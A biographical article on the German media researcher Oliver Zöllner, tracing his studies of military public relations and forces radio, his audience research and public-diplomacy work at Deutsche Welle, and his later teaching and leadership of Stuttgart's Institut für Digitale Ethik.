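# Oliver Zöllner: media researcher and co-founder of the Institut für Digitale Ethik in Stuttgart

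## Education and first studies of military communication, 1993 to 1997

Oliver Zöllner is a German media researcher. He teaches media research, media sociology, digital ethics and international communication at the Hochschule der Medien (HdM, Stuttgart Media University), a public university of applied sciences in Stuttgart. He is also one of the directors of its Institut für Digitale Ethik (IDE, Institute for Digital Ethics) and an honorary professor at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. In Germany, an honorary professor teaches part-time at one university and has a main post elsewhere.

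Most of the record of Zöllner's career comes from his own website, research worldwide. He writes there that he used to be a journalist and management consultant, but doesn't name employers or dates. His first book came out in 1993. From 1996 to 2006 he taught as a visiting lecturer; the author's note to his article *A quest for dialogue in international broadcasting* (2006) lists Bochum, Bonn, Dortmund, Dresden, Düsseldorf, Erfurt, Paderborn and Osnabrück. From 1997 to 2004 he also directed market and media research at Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's publicly funded international broadcaster, which produces radio, television and online services for audiences abroad. He has been on the Stuttgart faculty since 2006.

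It is unclear where Zöllner studied. He uses the title "Professor Dr." on his research worldwide home page, so he holds a doctorate, but he gives no university, degree, subject or year in his CV. He writes that his "academic roots" lie in research on communication in large organisations, such as media institutions and the military, and in the analysis of images, sounds and everyday objects. The first of these fields closely matches his books of the 1990s. The 1993 book may be a master's thesis and the 1996 book a doctoral dissertation, but neither can be confirmed. On his website, Zöllner calls the 1993 book a thesis without naming a degree or university, but he does not describe the 1996 book that way. Its length (370 pages) and the start of his university teaching in the same year would be consistent with a doctorate. He mentions in an interview, Place Brand Observer's *Oliver Zöllner of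 Stuttgart Media University on Place Branding in Germany*, that he comes from Bochum. He later taught at the university there, but this does not establish that he studied there.

### From psychological defence to dialogue

*Dialog als kommunikative Strategie* (1993), or "Dialogue as a Communicative Strategy", examines the public relations work of the Akademie der Bundeswehr für Information und Kommunikation (AIK), the German armed forces' Academy for Information and Communication. In 1989, just before the end of the Cold War, the Ministry of Defence decided to restructure and rename its Academy for Psychological Defence. Its successor, the AIK, began work in October 1990, the month of German unification. Zöllner writes that this transformation, which he did not consider pure coincidence, prompted his study.

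The predecessor, psychological defence, did very different work. Drews (2006) describes it in *Die Psychologische Kampfführung/Psychologische Verteidigung der Bundeswehr* as a government instrument for influencing the attitudes and behaviour of chosen groups on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Its main targets included members of the East German armed forces and West German soldiers, teachers, students and pupils. In the 1960s and early 1970s its troops sent leaflets into East Germany by balloon and rocket. At its school, which became an academy in 1987, soldiers learned to work out how "susceptible" a target group was and where an appeal might be effective. Loudspeaker crews learned to announce the appeal, set out selected facts, list what the listeners stood to gain or lose, tell them what to do and repeat the main points, in that order and preferably within 20 to 40 seconds.

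Zöllner wanted to know whether an organisation with this past, and with a chain of command, could talk with the public as an equal. He analysed documents, did research on site and interviewed commanders and staff. He found that the academy planned its public relations as open dialogue. At a time when Germans were arguing over the future of their armed forces and whether they needed any, the staff wanted to build trust and understanding with groups outside the military. They also accepted from the beginning that such conversations might fail, which Zöllner found remarkable in a military institution.

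In the book's abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, the dialogue he has in mind is "symmetric", a technical term in public relations theory. Zöllner explains the term in his 2006 article using four models of public relations that the American scholars James Grunig and Todd Hunt distinguished in 1984. In the first, an organisation simply seeks publicity. In the second, it gives out truthful information but omits what is unfavourable. In the third, it studies its public scientifically to find the messages most likely to win support, without changing its own conduct. The fourth, the "two-way symmetric" model, is the only one in which both sides bargain and both may change. Grunig conceded that this model is seldom the dominant one in practice. It also carries a risk, because nobody can fix the result in advance.

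### Communicative and strategic action

The academy's planners took their idea of dialogue from thinkers such as the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, above all from his *Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). Habermas distinguishes strategic action from communicative action. In strategic action, each party pursues its own goal, tries to influence the others' decisions, and cooperates only as far as this serves that goal. In communicative action, the parties first try to reach a common understanding of their situation and coordinate their plans on that basis.

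Understanding of this kind depends on the listener's freedom to object. In Zöllner's account of the theory, anyone who speaks in order to be understood makes three claims that a listener may accept or reject: that the facts are as stated (truth), that the speaker is acting within legitimate norms (rightness), and that the speaker means what he or she says (sincerity).

Suppose an officer tells the residents near a training ground that night firing will stop at ten o'clock. If she is acting communicatively, the residents can dispute whether it will stop then, whether the army is entitled to fire at night, and whether she means what she says, and a good objection may oblige her to change the timetable. If she is acting strategically, the timetable is already fixed, and she chooses her words to stop the complaints. She might well use the same words in both cases, but an objection can change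 the outcome only in the first. The old loudspeaker appeals were almost purely strategic, since the listeners could not reply and the speaker had already decided what they were to do.

Habermas's model is an ideal, and Zöllner concedes in the 2006 article that real conversations may never match it. Sincerity is especially hard to achieve. He quotes M. Jourdan, whose book on human communication the academy had also published in 1993, as saying that no form of discourse can make an untruthful speaker truthful.

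An organisation that adopts dialogue as its strategy presumably wants something from it, a further difficulty already present in the title of Zöllner's first book. On his website, Zöllner resolves this in the academy's favour by calling its strategy "decidedly un-strategic". He was warier in 2006, when writing about broadcasting. He called dialogue as a strategy a paradox in Habermas's terms, and thought that an institution which makes dialogue its ideology may be serving itself.

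The evidence from 1993 is not enough to decide between these readings. Zöllner interviewed the people who planned and ran the dialogue, and the academy he was studying published the book. Neither fact discredits his account of what the staff intended, which was a large part of his subject. But to show that the dialogue was symmetric, he would also have needed evidence from the other side, for instance from guests who had raised an objection and could say what came of it. The academy moved in 1994 to Strausberg, near Berlin. According to the Bundeswehr, the new premises had opened in 1985 as a conference centre of the East German armed forces, whose soldiers the academy's predecessor had once tried to reach by balloon.

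### Soldiers and their radio station

Zöllner next studied the British Forces Broadcasting Service (BFBS), which produced radio, and later television, for British forces in Germany from 1945 until 2020. It is an unusual case of international broadcasting because it broadcast in a foreign country to an intended audience that was British. In *BFBS* (1996), whose German subtitle means "A Friend Abroad", Zöllner examined what the station broadcast and how its listeners used it, using data from 1994 and 1995.

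He described the station's history and organisation, then analysed the format of two weeks of programmes on BFBS Radio 1. He also re-analysed internal surveys and held focus groups with British military personnel. These methods complement each other because a programme analysis shows what was broadcast, surveys can count the listeners, and focus groups can explain why people tune in, though only for a handful of them.

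He concluded that forces radio and television exist, among other things, to create a feeling of community among soldiers and to raise their morale. He calls them "the sugar icing on a sometimes bitter pill". He connected this with his earlier subject in a 1997 article whose title describes BFBS as a medium of "internal public relations". Maude Williams cites several of his articles, including this one, in *Französische Präsenz zeigen* (2021), her study of French forces radio in Berlin.

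*BFBS verbatim* (1997) contains research interviews and programme data. In one interview, on 8 February 1995, Zöllner met six soldiers of 7 Signals Regiment, aged 22 to 33, in a function room at a barracks in Krefeld. He began with easy questions about when work started, where the radios stood and when they were on. He then asked how important BFBS was to them and what they would do if it disappeared.

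One soldier said that a workshop without the radio was "just a big hall". Another mentioned the men in Bosnia, who could send live messages to their wives over the air. Television mattered less to the respondents. One said with a laugh that he would buy a satellite dish if the forces' television service closed. Another explained that on the radio somebody is actually talking to you. Zöllner concluded that for these men BFBS radio was part of the military way of life and reassured them that life was going on as normal.

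An officer of about 40 supervised the discussion and also took part in it, at times encouraging his men to answer. Zöllner recorded this in his fieldnote and added "bias possible". The transcript suggests that the officer had some influence. When Zöllner asked what would happen if BFBS were switched off, two soldiers dismissed the idea, the officer said that it wouldn't happen, and one of the two then repeated the officer's words. Zöllner then asked about a permanent closure. The officer gave the most emphatic reply, recalling that he had given up most of a week during the Gulf War to get antennas and other equipment in place for the troops' radio. His answer is useful evidence of what the station meant to the people in charge, but we can learn little from it about the ranks. The soldiers did also offer views of their own. Just before the officer's reply, one had said that the loss would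 not be "that critical" for anybody working alone.

Zöllner's wording may have influenced the soldiers' answers as much as the officer's presence did. He asked whether BFBS was "your" community radio, and a soldier answered "Definitely". He then asked whether it fostered a "community feeling", and another agreed. Zöllner introduced the word "community" in this passage and later used it to state his main finding. The finding also rests on the men's earlier description of the same station echoing through the workshops all day. One of them had also joked about the trouble awaiting anyone who tuned to something else, which suggests that the fellowship came with some pressure to conform.

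Discussions like this one can show what soldiers used the radio for and how they explained it to a stranger, but not how many others felt the same. They also cannot show that BFBS raised morale, which would require a comparison with similar troops who had no such station. Zöllner later took a similar view of measuring the success of campaigns that promote cities and countries. He told Place Brand Observer that too many factors shape a place's image for a single survey to control, and that interviews and focus groups could add insight but not precision.

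### The German listeners

More than twenty years after his first book on BFBS, Zöllner returned to the station to write about its German listeners. His chapter *Großbritanniens Militärrundfunk und die "Westernisierung" deutscher Hörer* (2019) appeared in a volume on the British in Westphalia. Historians use "Westernisation" to describe how West Germans took up Western ideas and culture after the war. In the subtitle, Zöllner calls BFBS an unintended measure of British public diplomacy, meaning a state's communication with the publics of other countries. His focus groups of the 1990s could not have shown the station's influence on German listeners, because they were held with British personnel. BFBS certainly had a German audience. Williams notes that young people in both German states liked the British and American forces' stations for their music and disc jockeys.

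It is less certain that anyone in London meant to win those listeners over. Williams cites Zöllner's chapter when she writes that the French, like the British and the Americans, clearly aimed to use their station for public diplomacy towards the Germans, which is hard to reconcile with his word "unintended". Her documents on the French include a 1955 memorandum in which French officials complained that American and British army transmitters in the heart of West Germany were constantly spreading English language and culture, and said they wanted a network of their own. The memorandum is good evidence that the French saw an effect and envied it, but it does not show that the British had planned it.

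## Audience research at Deutsche Welle and work on public diplomacy

Deutsche Welle (DW) existed to reach audiences abroad, whereas BFBS had German listeners whether or not it was meant to. A federal law of 1997 required DW to give its audiences a comprehensive picture of political, cultural and economic life in Germany and to explain German views on important questions. As DW's head of research from 1997 to 2004, Zöllner had to find out whether people were listening or watching, and what they thought of the programmes.

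He described the work in *Deutsches Auslandsfernsehen* (2002), an article on the television channel DW-TV. His department designed each study and developed the questionnaires with the relevant editors. It usually hired a local market research institute to do the interviews, then analysed the answers itself. DW still does this kind of research, and the law governing the broadcaster requires it to keep assessing its programmes and their effects.

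### Counting a scattered audience

In Germany, television ratings come from a panel of households with metering devices. Zöllner knew this field well, having edited *Fernsehforschung in Deutschland* (1998) with Walter Klingler and Gunnar Roters. This two-volume handbook of German television research contains 50 articles and runs to more than 1,000 pages. But few other countries had household panels, and those panels would have included too few viewers of a foreign niche channel to measure its audience.

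So DW had to interview people, who were often hard to reach. In Bangladesh only about 2 percent of households had a telephone. Where there were no roads, interviewers went on foot. A survey of Indonesia, with its 10,000 islands, could in practice cover about 90 percent of the population. In Afghanistan under the Taliban, researchers could question only male heads of household. Zöllner also warned that people in East Asia dislike answering no, which would inflate audience figures if interviewers ask whether they have watched.

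DW's standard measure counted weekly viewers, people who had watched at least once in the past week. An alternative measure counts regular viewers, people who watch at least once a week. Someone who watched DW-TV for the first time yesterday is a weekly viewer but not a regular one. Neither measure shows how long people watched.

By 2001 DW estimated that 22 million people watched the channel each week and that 97 million knew of it. Roland Schürhoff had calculated these totals from national surveys, using regional averages to fill the gaps. Such averages are risky when audiences differ as widely as these did. About 560,000 people watched each week in Kosovo, or 35 percent of its adults, compared with about 600,000 in all of Russia. The totals also left out Africa and northern and western Europe for lack of data, so they may have been too low.

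The national figures were also imprecise. In Bangladesh, 340,000 weekly viewers were about 0.4 percent of adults, which would be eight people in a sample of 2,000. Chance alone could have made that number four or thirteen. Zöllner acknowledged that surveys usually included too few users for DW to break them down by age or education.

The radio figures are even harder to interpret. Zöllner gave 28 million weekly listeners in 2002. In his 2006 article he repeated DW's newer figure of 65 million and noted that the method behind it was undisclosed. The increase probably owes more to new surveys or a new method than to new listeners. In a later evaluation, DW conceded that in many regions its services had fewer users than those of other international broadcasters, in some cases far fewer, but added that many competitors offered much more and had stronger roots in the regions.

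### CIBAR and its conference volumes

Researchers at other international stations had the same difficulties and discussed them at the annual meetings of CIBAR, the Conference of International Broadcasters' Audience Research Services. The association also published guidelines that included a common definition of the weekly viewer, which was needed to compare one station's audience with another's.

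Zöllner edited four volumes of CIBAR papers. The first, *An Essential Link With Audiences Worldwide* (2002), came out of a conference in Cologne in 2000 and reprints the guidelines. Much of it concerns radio and how to count its listeners, as in Colin Wilding's chapter "151 Million Listeners - But What Does It Mean?" The volume already includes a short section on the internet.

*Reaching Audiences Worldwide* (2003), which includes papers from Washington and Stockholm, begins to address how to measure a station's audience across several media. This is difficult because simply adding DW's shortwave and website audiences together double-counts anyone who uses both. *Beyond Borders* (2004) has a section on internet research, including a study by Zöllner and Schürhoff of the content and usability of websites. *Targeting International Audiences* (2005) includes chapters on mobile phones in China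 and on an index of internet effectiveness.

In his introduction to the 2005 volume, R. Eugene Parta recalled that only a few years earlier the field had mainly measured the size and behaviour of radio audiences. Now it also had to cover the internet, television and mobile phones, preferably with "single-source data", which record one person's use of all these media together. Radio was still important. In the same volume, Graham Mytton attacked the "myths" of shortwave's decline, while Wilding urged broadcasters to face the facts.

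Several chapters in these volumes discuss the dangers of this work. People who listen to a station that their government jams or bans have good reason to deny it to an interviewer. Parta looked back at Cold War surveys of Soviet travellers, conducted to try to learn about an audience that researchers could not reach inside the Soviet Union. Lewis Harper wrote about political risk in research for Radio Free Asia. *Media Research in the Arab World and the Audience Challenge* (2010) still lists hostile attitudes among the difficulties that fieldworkers meet.

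### Finding German-Chileans in the telephone book

International broadcasters also address emigrants and their descendants, who may be too few to be found in a national survey. Zöllner had worked on this problem in the United States, where DW and Germany's two public television networks launched the pay channel GERMAN TV in 2002. He and two co-authors reported on two surveys of the channel's market potential in *Reaching Audiences Worldwide*. He wanted a cheaper method for southern Chile and set out a procedure in *Generating Samples of Diasporic Minority Populations* (2005).

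Chile had about 20,000 German speakers in a population of 15.1 million, so a random national sample of 1,000 people would include one or two of them. Researchers had no access to an official register of residents, so Zöllner used the telephone directory. Its great advantage over the directory in neighbouring Argentina was that it printed both of a person's family names, the father's followed by the mother's.

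He looked for four kinds of entry. In the first, only the father's family name is German, and in the second, only the mother's is. In the third, both family names are German but the given names are Spanish, as in Bernardo Carlos Scheel Thieck. In the fourth, all the names are German.

Zöllner wanted a list of 1,000 people. He chose twelve towns and villages, most of them founded by German colonists, with about 67,660 entries in 864 columns of the directory. He went through the columns in random order and took at most one name from each. He searched the first column from the top for a German father's name, the second for a German mother's name, and so on through the four kinds of name before starting again. If the first pass produced too few names, he would search the columns again, this time from the bottom.

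A trial of the first pass produced 397 names. In 150 of them, only the mother's name was German, and a directory like Argentina's would have hidden all of these. About 60 percent of the sample had one German family name, 21 percent had two German family names and Spanish given names, and 19 percent had only German names. Zöllner called this "quite a natural distribution".

However, the sampling procedure partly produced that distribution. Each kind of name had about 216 columns, so it could yield no more than about 216 people, no matter how common it was. A column with five German mothers' names counted the same as a column with one. The more common kinds are therefore probably even more common in the directory than in the sample, and anyone using the sample to describe the whole community would have to weight the answers.

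Zöllner acknowledged other limits. Only about 64 percent of households in the twelve places had a listed telephone, although he thought German-Chileans were more likely than others to have one. He also noted that his search would miss a woman with only Spanish names, even if she spoke German and considered herself German-Chilean. He did not claim that the sample was representative, and he recommended fieldwork to find out whether the people with German names felt German.

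### What viewers thought of Germany

Zöllner could learn more about why people watched from DW's group discussions. In Toronto in 1999 and Buenos Aires in 2000, his department had test viewers without a German background discuss DW-TV. They wanted more news from Europe than their own stations carried. Many complained that these stations chose their news from too American a viewpoint, and they found CNN sensational. Current viewers of DW-TV rated it among the best international channels. Their praise helps explain why they watched, but because they had already chosen the channel, they could hardly represent the public of either city.

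The Buenos Aires study, which included individual interviews, also dealt with Germany's image. Zöllner found that DW-TV seemed to affect how people pictured Germany, and that they also seemed to judge the channel by their existing ideas of the country, many of which were out of date.

In national surveys in Russia, the United States, Canada and Australia, DW asked respondents what came to mind when they thought of Germany and how much they liked the country. Nazism, the Oktoberfest, beer and cars came up often. DW users gave more varied answers, mentioned the Nazi past less often and liked Germany more than other respondents did. Zöllner called the greater liking a "direct effect" of DW.

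The surveys don't justify that phrase. People who like Germany may be more inclined to watch a German channel, which would produce the same figures even if the programmes changed nobody's mind. Zöllner allows for this in his account of Buenos Aires. In the title of a chapter he cites, Schürhoff also asks whether use of DW "reflects" attitudes to Germany. To separate the two explanations, DW would have had to question the same people before and after they began to watch.

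### Testing the claim of dialogue

Zöllner ends the 2002 article by defending the broadcaster, writing that it would be fatal to leave Germany's image to the stereotypes of CNN and Hollywood. He had also edited *Sagt die Wahrheit: Die bringen uns um!* (2001), a book about the pressures on news from abroad. Its title, "Tell the truth: they're killing us!", is the cry of a Chechen woman that one contributor recorded. In the book, reporters and academics discuss censorship, public relations agencies and dubious sources in wartime, and one chapter examines DW's role in Ethiopia and Eritrea.

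By 2006 Zöllner was more sceptical of DW. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, DW had expanded its Arabic services and presented them as a dialogue with the Arab world. Its director-general, Erik Bettermann, said in 2005 that a new Arabic television newscast would strengthen DW in "an important market" and intensify this dialogue. Zöllner questioned whether it was a dialogue. He applied a standard drawn from Habermas and the symmetric model of public relations, which requires that audience objections be able to change what the broadcaster does.

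Zöllner found some evidence in DW's favour. DW's Arabic radio service had a weekly 15-minute programme called "Dialogue of Cultures", in which writers and intellectuals argued about current affairs. Audience reactions suggested that DW's discussion programmes featured serious debate. With Abir Lucassen, he had also studied DW's radio, television and online services in Egypt, Morocco and Syria, mainly using qualitative methods. A 27-year-old Syrian told them that DW reported "without preferring one side over the other". Others praised DW as a link between Europe and the Arab countries.

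Other evidence pointed to the limits of the exchange. DW chose which listeners' letters to read out. A reader of Qantara, a website on the Islamic world that DW helped to produce, complained that most articles gave an outsider's view. The interviewees wanted to be heard as well as informed, but most of them also objected to foreign stations criticising their societies. "I will not accept any foreign broadcaster coming to my country and criticising us," said a 28-year-old Moroccan. Such a restriction, though it came from the audience, also makes a dialogue asymmetric.

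Zöllner then asked who benefits from the talk of dialogue. He drew on a 2002 study by B. William Silcock, who had found that DW's television news framed stories through Germany's Nazi past, with war and guilt as common themes. Zöllner argued that presenting Germany as a broker of understanding shows how far it has moved from that past. He called this a possible "strategy of redemption" and added that it suited German economic interests in the region. The government did not have to order it, because the broadcaster and the country shared the same story about themselves.

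Zöllner classed DW's efforts as asymmetric because DW set the terms, and wrote that they "may seem like" a unilateral and self-serving strategy. But he warned against a premature conclusion, since nobody had yet assessed how deep or sincere the dialogue in the programmes was. He called for analyses of the programmes, observation of editors at work and long-term opinion surveys. He also wanted to know whether the German idea of dialogue suited Arab audiences.

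The caution is right, because much of the evidence consists of laws, speeches and press releases, which show how DW wished to appear. The article gives no example of an Arab listener's objection leading to a change in a programme, or of editors considering an objection and dismissing it. Zöllner had some views from the public, which his study of the military academy lacked, but he had not observed the editors.

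Zöllner had left DW only two years before, as he disclosed in the biographical note at the end of the article. His old job gave him a knowledge of the institution that few outsiders had. It also made him part of what he was judging, because an audience research department can serve the asymmetric kind of public relations that he now found at DW. Zöllner insists on DW's merits as a reliable source where governments censor the media, but the article doesn't read as a favour to a former employer. His tone had changed since 2002, but this doesn't prove that he had held back while DW employed him, since he was now asking a different question. His position matters most where readers have to take his word, as when he stated that DW's Arab audiences were "very small" and that no figures were available for publication.

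In 2006 Zöllner published the volume *Der Blick der Anderen* ("The Others' View"), which grew out of a 2005 conference on how media in Africa, Asia and Latin America portray Europe. Contributors described the media of India, Indonesia and the Arab world, among others, and Zöllner added case studies of censorship.

### Later use of the argument and nation branding

Carola Richter took up one of his proposals in *International broadcasting and intercultural dialogue* (2008). She compared DW's Arabic newscasts with those of Al Jazeera and Al Arabiya on four days in 2006 and 2007, coding 634 news items. About half of the two Arab channels' items concerned the Arab world and Israel, compared with less than a fifth of DW's. More than half of DW's items concerned Germany and Europe. DW reported on a cobra guarding a shoe at Harrods in London, but not on a protest by Egyptian judges or a sit-in by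 Tunisian lawyers demanding freedom of speech.

Richter wrote that her results confirmed Zöllner's conclusion, and quoted his words about a self-serving strategy, but left out the warning that directly follows them. Her figures are good evidence that DW's news had little to do with its viewers' lives, which makes a conversation unlikely. But they aren't evidence of DW's motives, and a broadcaster with a legal duty to explain Germany will naturally report on it a good deal. Four days is also a short period, although she found no appreciable change between the two years.

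Zöllner continued to write about public diplomacy as the media changed. In an essay for Public Diplomacy Magazine (2011), he called for a new form of public diplomacy for the age of social networks, when people's allegiances no longer follow territory. In 2024 he wrote a handbook chapter on digital diplomacy. He was also interested in nation branding, the use of marketing methods to manage a country's reputation. Kaefer (2021), in *Dr. Oliver Zöllner on Place Branding in Germany*, included him in a guide to the field. Zöllner had doubts about measuring a place's image by survey, and these apply equally to the "direct effect" he had credited to DW in 2002.

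## The Stuttgart professorship and the Institut für Digitale Ethik

Since 2006 Zöllner has taught in the Hochschule der Medien's bachelor's programme in Digital and Media Economics and its master's programmes in Media Management and Corporate Communication. The university has about 5,500 students, according to its annual research report, *Forschungsbericht 2025* (2026). An undated profile from his publisher, Franz Steiner Verlag's *Oliver Zöllner*, lists him as professor of media research and media sociology, while Science Media Center's *Prof. Dr. Oliver Zöllner* gives his subject as media research and digital ethics.

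He began teaching as an honorary professor in Düsseldorf in the same year. He teaches in the Social Sciences bachelor's programme and the Political Communication master's programme. He gave one seminar there every semester until the winter of 2011/12, and has given one every winter since.

### From public relations to digitality

Zöllner's website has a list, *Academic teaching*, of every course he has taught since 1996. It shows that much of his work in Stuttgart has hardly changed. He taught methods of social research in 39 of the 42 semesters from summer 2006 to winter 2026/27, and statistics in 40.

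His other courses did change. He taught corporate communication and public relations almost every semester until 2011, then only three more times, the last in summer 2016. In the winter semester of 2015/16 he taught his master's courses in quantitative and qualitative media research for the last time and introduced "Digitality and society" and "Empirical research on digital society". Digitality is the condition of living in a society permeated by digital technology, and digitalisation is the process that leads to it. Judging by the titles, he continued to teach master's students empirical research, but now with digital society as the subject.

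That winter he also began teaching a master's course on his old subject, public diplomacy and nation branding. He taught all three new courses every winter up to 2025/26, but none is on his list for winter 2026/27.

His teaching changed more sharply in Düsseldorf. Until early 2019 his seminars there were mostly about international communication, migrants' media and nation branding. Since the following winter they have all been about digital ethics. He wrote in the description of the first one, *Social media, digitisation and the everyday*, that people were starting to see themselves less as autonomous individuals and more as parts of new collectives. He found this paradoxical, because companies such as Amazon and Facebook promise to treat each customer as an individual. The students were to finish by writing a manifesto on human autonomy "at the Dawn of Artificial Intelligence".

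### The seminar on artificial intelligence

In winter 2024/25 Zöllner replaced this seminar with one on the ethics of digitality and artificial intelligence. The current run has eight Friday sessions between 23 October 2026 and 29 January 2027. In the course description, *Living in virtual worlds*, he writes that programs that generate text, images and music call human creativity into question and disrupt many professions, but also make room for new ideas. He asks what values people are negotiating for life in digitising societies, and how they should deal with the permanent exploitation of their data, which he calls "people-farming". He also asks whether we are happy with this existence or "just too lazy to care".

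Much of this wording goes back to 2019, including the central question of what it means to be human in the digital age. The main addition for 2026/27 is a special focus on art, aesthetics and creativity.

Zöllner recommends starting with Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), which he takes as a call to put oneself inside the situation. Nagel argued something closer to the opposite, that imagining ourselves behaving like a bat tells us only what that would be like for us, not what it is like for the bat. Applied to a chatbot, Nagel's argument is a reason not to rely on empathy. Zöllner's advice makes more sense if he means the situation of the people who live with these systems, but his wording doesn't make this clear.

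The seminar's reading list includes David Chalmers's book on virtual worlds, Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance capitalism, and an encyclical on artificial intelligence that Pope Leo XIV issued in May 2026. It also includes an article by Timothy Aylsworth and Clinton Castro on whether students should use ChatGPT to write their papers. The question is a practical one for the seminar's students, who must write a term paper of 12 to 15 pages if they want full credit.

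The American scholar David Gunkel, who has written on the moral and legal status of robots, has six entries on the list, up from two when Zöllner first announced *Living in virtual worlds* in 2024. The list no longer includes Sarah Spiekermann's *Digitale Ethik* or Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld's *Digitaler Humanismus*, two German-language books that had been on the lists since 2019. Both set out a general ethics for the digital age, while many of the newer titles deal specifically with AI.

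### The founding of the institute

Zöllner had been in Stuttgart for more than seven years when the Hochschule der Medien (HdM) announced the Institut für Digitale Ethik in its press release *Neues Dialogforum* on 19 December 2013. The institute opened on 13 January 2014. Three professors from the media economics programme led it jointly: Petra Grimm, a media scholar and the university's ethics officer; Tobias Keber, a media lawyer; and Zöllner, a communication scholar. Zöllner can fairly be called a co-founder, as can Keber.

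The three wanted a forum where media scholars, people working in the media and policymakers could exchange ideas. They also wanted to alert the public to ethical problems and offer expert advice to anyone who needed it. They thought awareness of media ethics had grown in Germany, most recently through the debate over Facebook and spying by American and British intelligence services, but that the subject was still weakly established in universities. The HdM called the institute the first of its kind in the German-speaking countries, and still calls it the only one in Germany.

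*Vorgestellt* (2014), the institute's description of its programme in the journal MedienWirtschaft, lists eight fields of work. They include privacy, surveillance and cyberbullying, but also electronic waste and degrading conditions in the factories that make the devices. The founders were also considering a certificate for media services, which they nicknamed a "media ethics TÜV" after the German associations that inspect cars. The institute's later flyer, *Was ist Digitale Ethik?*, lists a certificate called "Ethikum" under teaching, but none for media services.

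Much of what the institute took on already existed. Its book series on media ethics had reached twelve volumes by early 2014, and the Hochschule der Medien (HdM) had held symposia on the subject for more than a decade. In its press release *Tagung „IDEepolis 2016“* (2016), the HdM said that the institute built on almost 20 years of teaching and research in media ethics. Grimm became a professor at the HdM in 1998, eight years before Zöllner arrived, according to Franz Steiner Verlag's *Petra Grimm*.

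### Grimm, Keber and the present leadership

Grimm spoke for the institute's leadership when it was founded, and journalists and event organisers later introduced her as its director, but she, Keber and Zöllner continued to share the title. When the federal justice minister, Katarina Barley, came to the HdM for a public discussion on 26 March 2019, Grimm sat on the panel, Keber moderated and Zöllner gave the introduction. The state data protection authority's announcement, *Diskussion mit Bundesjustizministerin Katarina Barley* (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2019), described each of them as head of the institute.

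Stefan Brink, then the state's data protection commissioner, was also on that panel. Keber now holds the same office. DataGuidance's *Baden-Württemberg* (2023) reported that the state parliament elected him in May 2023, and heise online's *Data protection protects the weaker against powerful actors* reports that he took up the post in July. The undated flyer shows Keber on the institute's board with Grimm and Zöllner, so it almost certainly dates from before he took office. He was still one of the three organisers of the institute's conference in June 2023, and he returned for the 2025 conference as a guest speaker on data protection and AI law in education.

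Grimm retired between the 2025 and 2026 conferences. At the 2026 conference, on 17 June, she gave a keynote as professor emerita and the institute said farewell to her. As of July 2026, the Hochschule der Medien's page *Institute for Digital Ethics* lists only Zöllner under "Management". PhilPeople still described him as "one of the directors" in June 2026, but that description probably dates from when there were several.

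Clarissa Henning's position is less clear. She is the university Senate's representative for ethics, and she and Zöllner represented the institute at the 2026 conference, but the university lists her neither under the institute's management nor among its six other team members. Zöllner leads the institute, but it is uncertain whether he does so alone in practice.

### Conferences, an award and advice for the public

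The institute holds an annual conference called IDEepolis. The first, in 2014, was by invitation only and dealt with anonymity and transparency. Later ones were free to the public and covered subjects such as the future of work (2016) and digital health care (2023).

The last two conferences were about AI. The 2025 conference focused on education, and its programme lists a talk by Zöllner on the ethics of learning languages with AI (Institut für Digitale Ethik, 2025). The 2026 programme is titled *Die verlockende Leichtigkeit der KI* ("The Tempting Ease of AI") (Institut für Digitale Ethik, 2026). Jessica Szczuka spoke on romantic and sexual relationships with chatbots, and Anna Strasser asked whether AI systems make better friends. Gunkel gave a keynote entitled "Does Writing Have a Future?", also the title of one of his articles on Zöllner's reading list.

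The conference and the Düsseldorf seminar share a theme as well as speakers. The conference organisers asked whether machines that seem to understand amount to a *Kränkung* of humanity, Sigmund Freud's word for the blows science had dealt to human self-regard. Zöllner likewise writes in his course description that AI may be "insulting" our traditional idea of what is essentially human. He probably had a large part in planning the conference programme.

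At each conference, students present META, the institute's media ethics award for journalism. The 2026 ceremony was the 22nd, so the award is much older than the institute. The course behind it won a state teaching prize in 2011. For the 2025/26 award, 51 students spent two semesters analysing radio and television reports on how AI is changing society. They used a set of criteria called the MediaCharta to look for reports that encourage reflection, distinguish carefully between competing interests and arguments, and show why the subject matters ethically. Grimm introduced the award at the 2025 ceremony. Zöllner did so in 2026 as project leader and has taught the course since that summer.

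The institute's best-known advice for the public is the "10 commandments of digital ethics". Grimm said in an interview, TÜV NORD's *Petra Grimm* (2019), that she wrote them with her students. By then they were available in seven languages, on a postcard and in a booklet with an everyday story for each commandment. Under the first two, users should reveal as little about themselves as possible and not accept being watched or having their data collected. The next three are about checking sources, helping people who are being bullied and respecting others' dignity.

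The second commandment is hard to follow. The institute had pointed out in 2014 that many people get seemingly free services by silently agreeing to hand over their data, often without being able to see how the business works. A user who refuses may lose access. Grimm's master's students also wrote ten guidelines for companies, which are better placed to change this.

### Funded research

The institute lists three publicly funded research projects in its undated flyer. The federal research ministry funded KoFFI, on safe and controllable interaction between drivers and autonomous vehicles, and PräDiSiKo, on communication that helps prevent digital security problems. The state science ministry funded LAPS, which analysed data about students (learning analytics) to study exam performance and academic success. The flyer does not include the projects' partners, funding amounts or results, or Zöllner's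 role in them.

The flyer also mentions "ethics by design" as a field of research. In this procedure, Grimm explained in the 2019 interview, ethicists and engineers work together from the first idea onwards. They begin with an ethical and legal review, including empirical studies, to find out which values the product affects. The developers then build the findings into the design, evaluate the result and change it if necessary.

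LAPS shows why such a review is useful. A university might analyse exam data to find students who need help, but a student who took the second commandment seriously could object to being watched like this. Before collecting any data, the system's designers would have to decide which data they need and who may see it.

### Present roles

The table gives Zöllner's roles as of late 2026, with the most recent evidence for each.

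| Role | Source and date |
|---|---|
| Professor at the HdM | *Academic teaching*, courses up to winter 2026/27 |
| Honorary professor in Düsseldorf | Zöllner, course description for winter 2026/27 |
| Head of the Institut für Digitale Ethik | Hochschule der Medien, July 2026 |
| Project leader of the META award | Institut für Digitale Ethik, June 2026 |
| Member of the HdM's Ethics Committee | Hochschule der Medien, July 2026 |
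| Chairman of the campus radio association | HORADS 88,6, notice for courses in early 2025 (older evidence) |
| Coordinator of the Media Creation & Management programme | Franz Steiner Verlag, undated (older evidence) |

The Ethics Committee advises researchers, at their request, on planned studies with human subjects. Zöllner is one of its two members from the Faculty of Electronic Media, according to the Hochschule der Medien's *Commissions*. He is also Henning's deputy on the commission that investigates academic misconduct, whose term runs until August 2029.

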